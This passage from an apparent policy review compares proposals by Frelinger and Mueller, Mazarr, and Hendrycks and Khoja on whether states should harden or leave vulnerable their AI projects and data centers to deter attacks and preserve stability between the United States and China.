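Several of the doubters would rather make attacks pointless than threaten them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that attacking it isn't worthwhile, and to prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They present this as a way to avoid disaster whatever happens in the AI race, without trying to win or slow it. Mazarr would also have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects AI to improve unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would justify a war.

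These proposals conflict with MAIM over whether data centers should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, because a project that nobody can stop would frighten everyone else. Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and harden AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to strike it. Mueller acknowledges in his chapter that the more a country protects itself, the less it can reassure rivals by staying vulnerable. He favors measures that reduce the damage from an attack without adding offensive power, although companies may resist paying for them.
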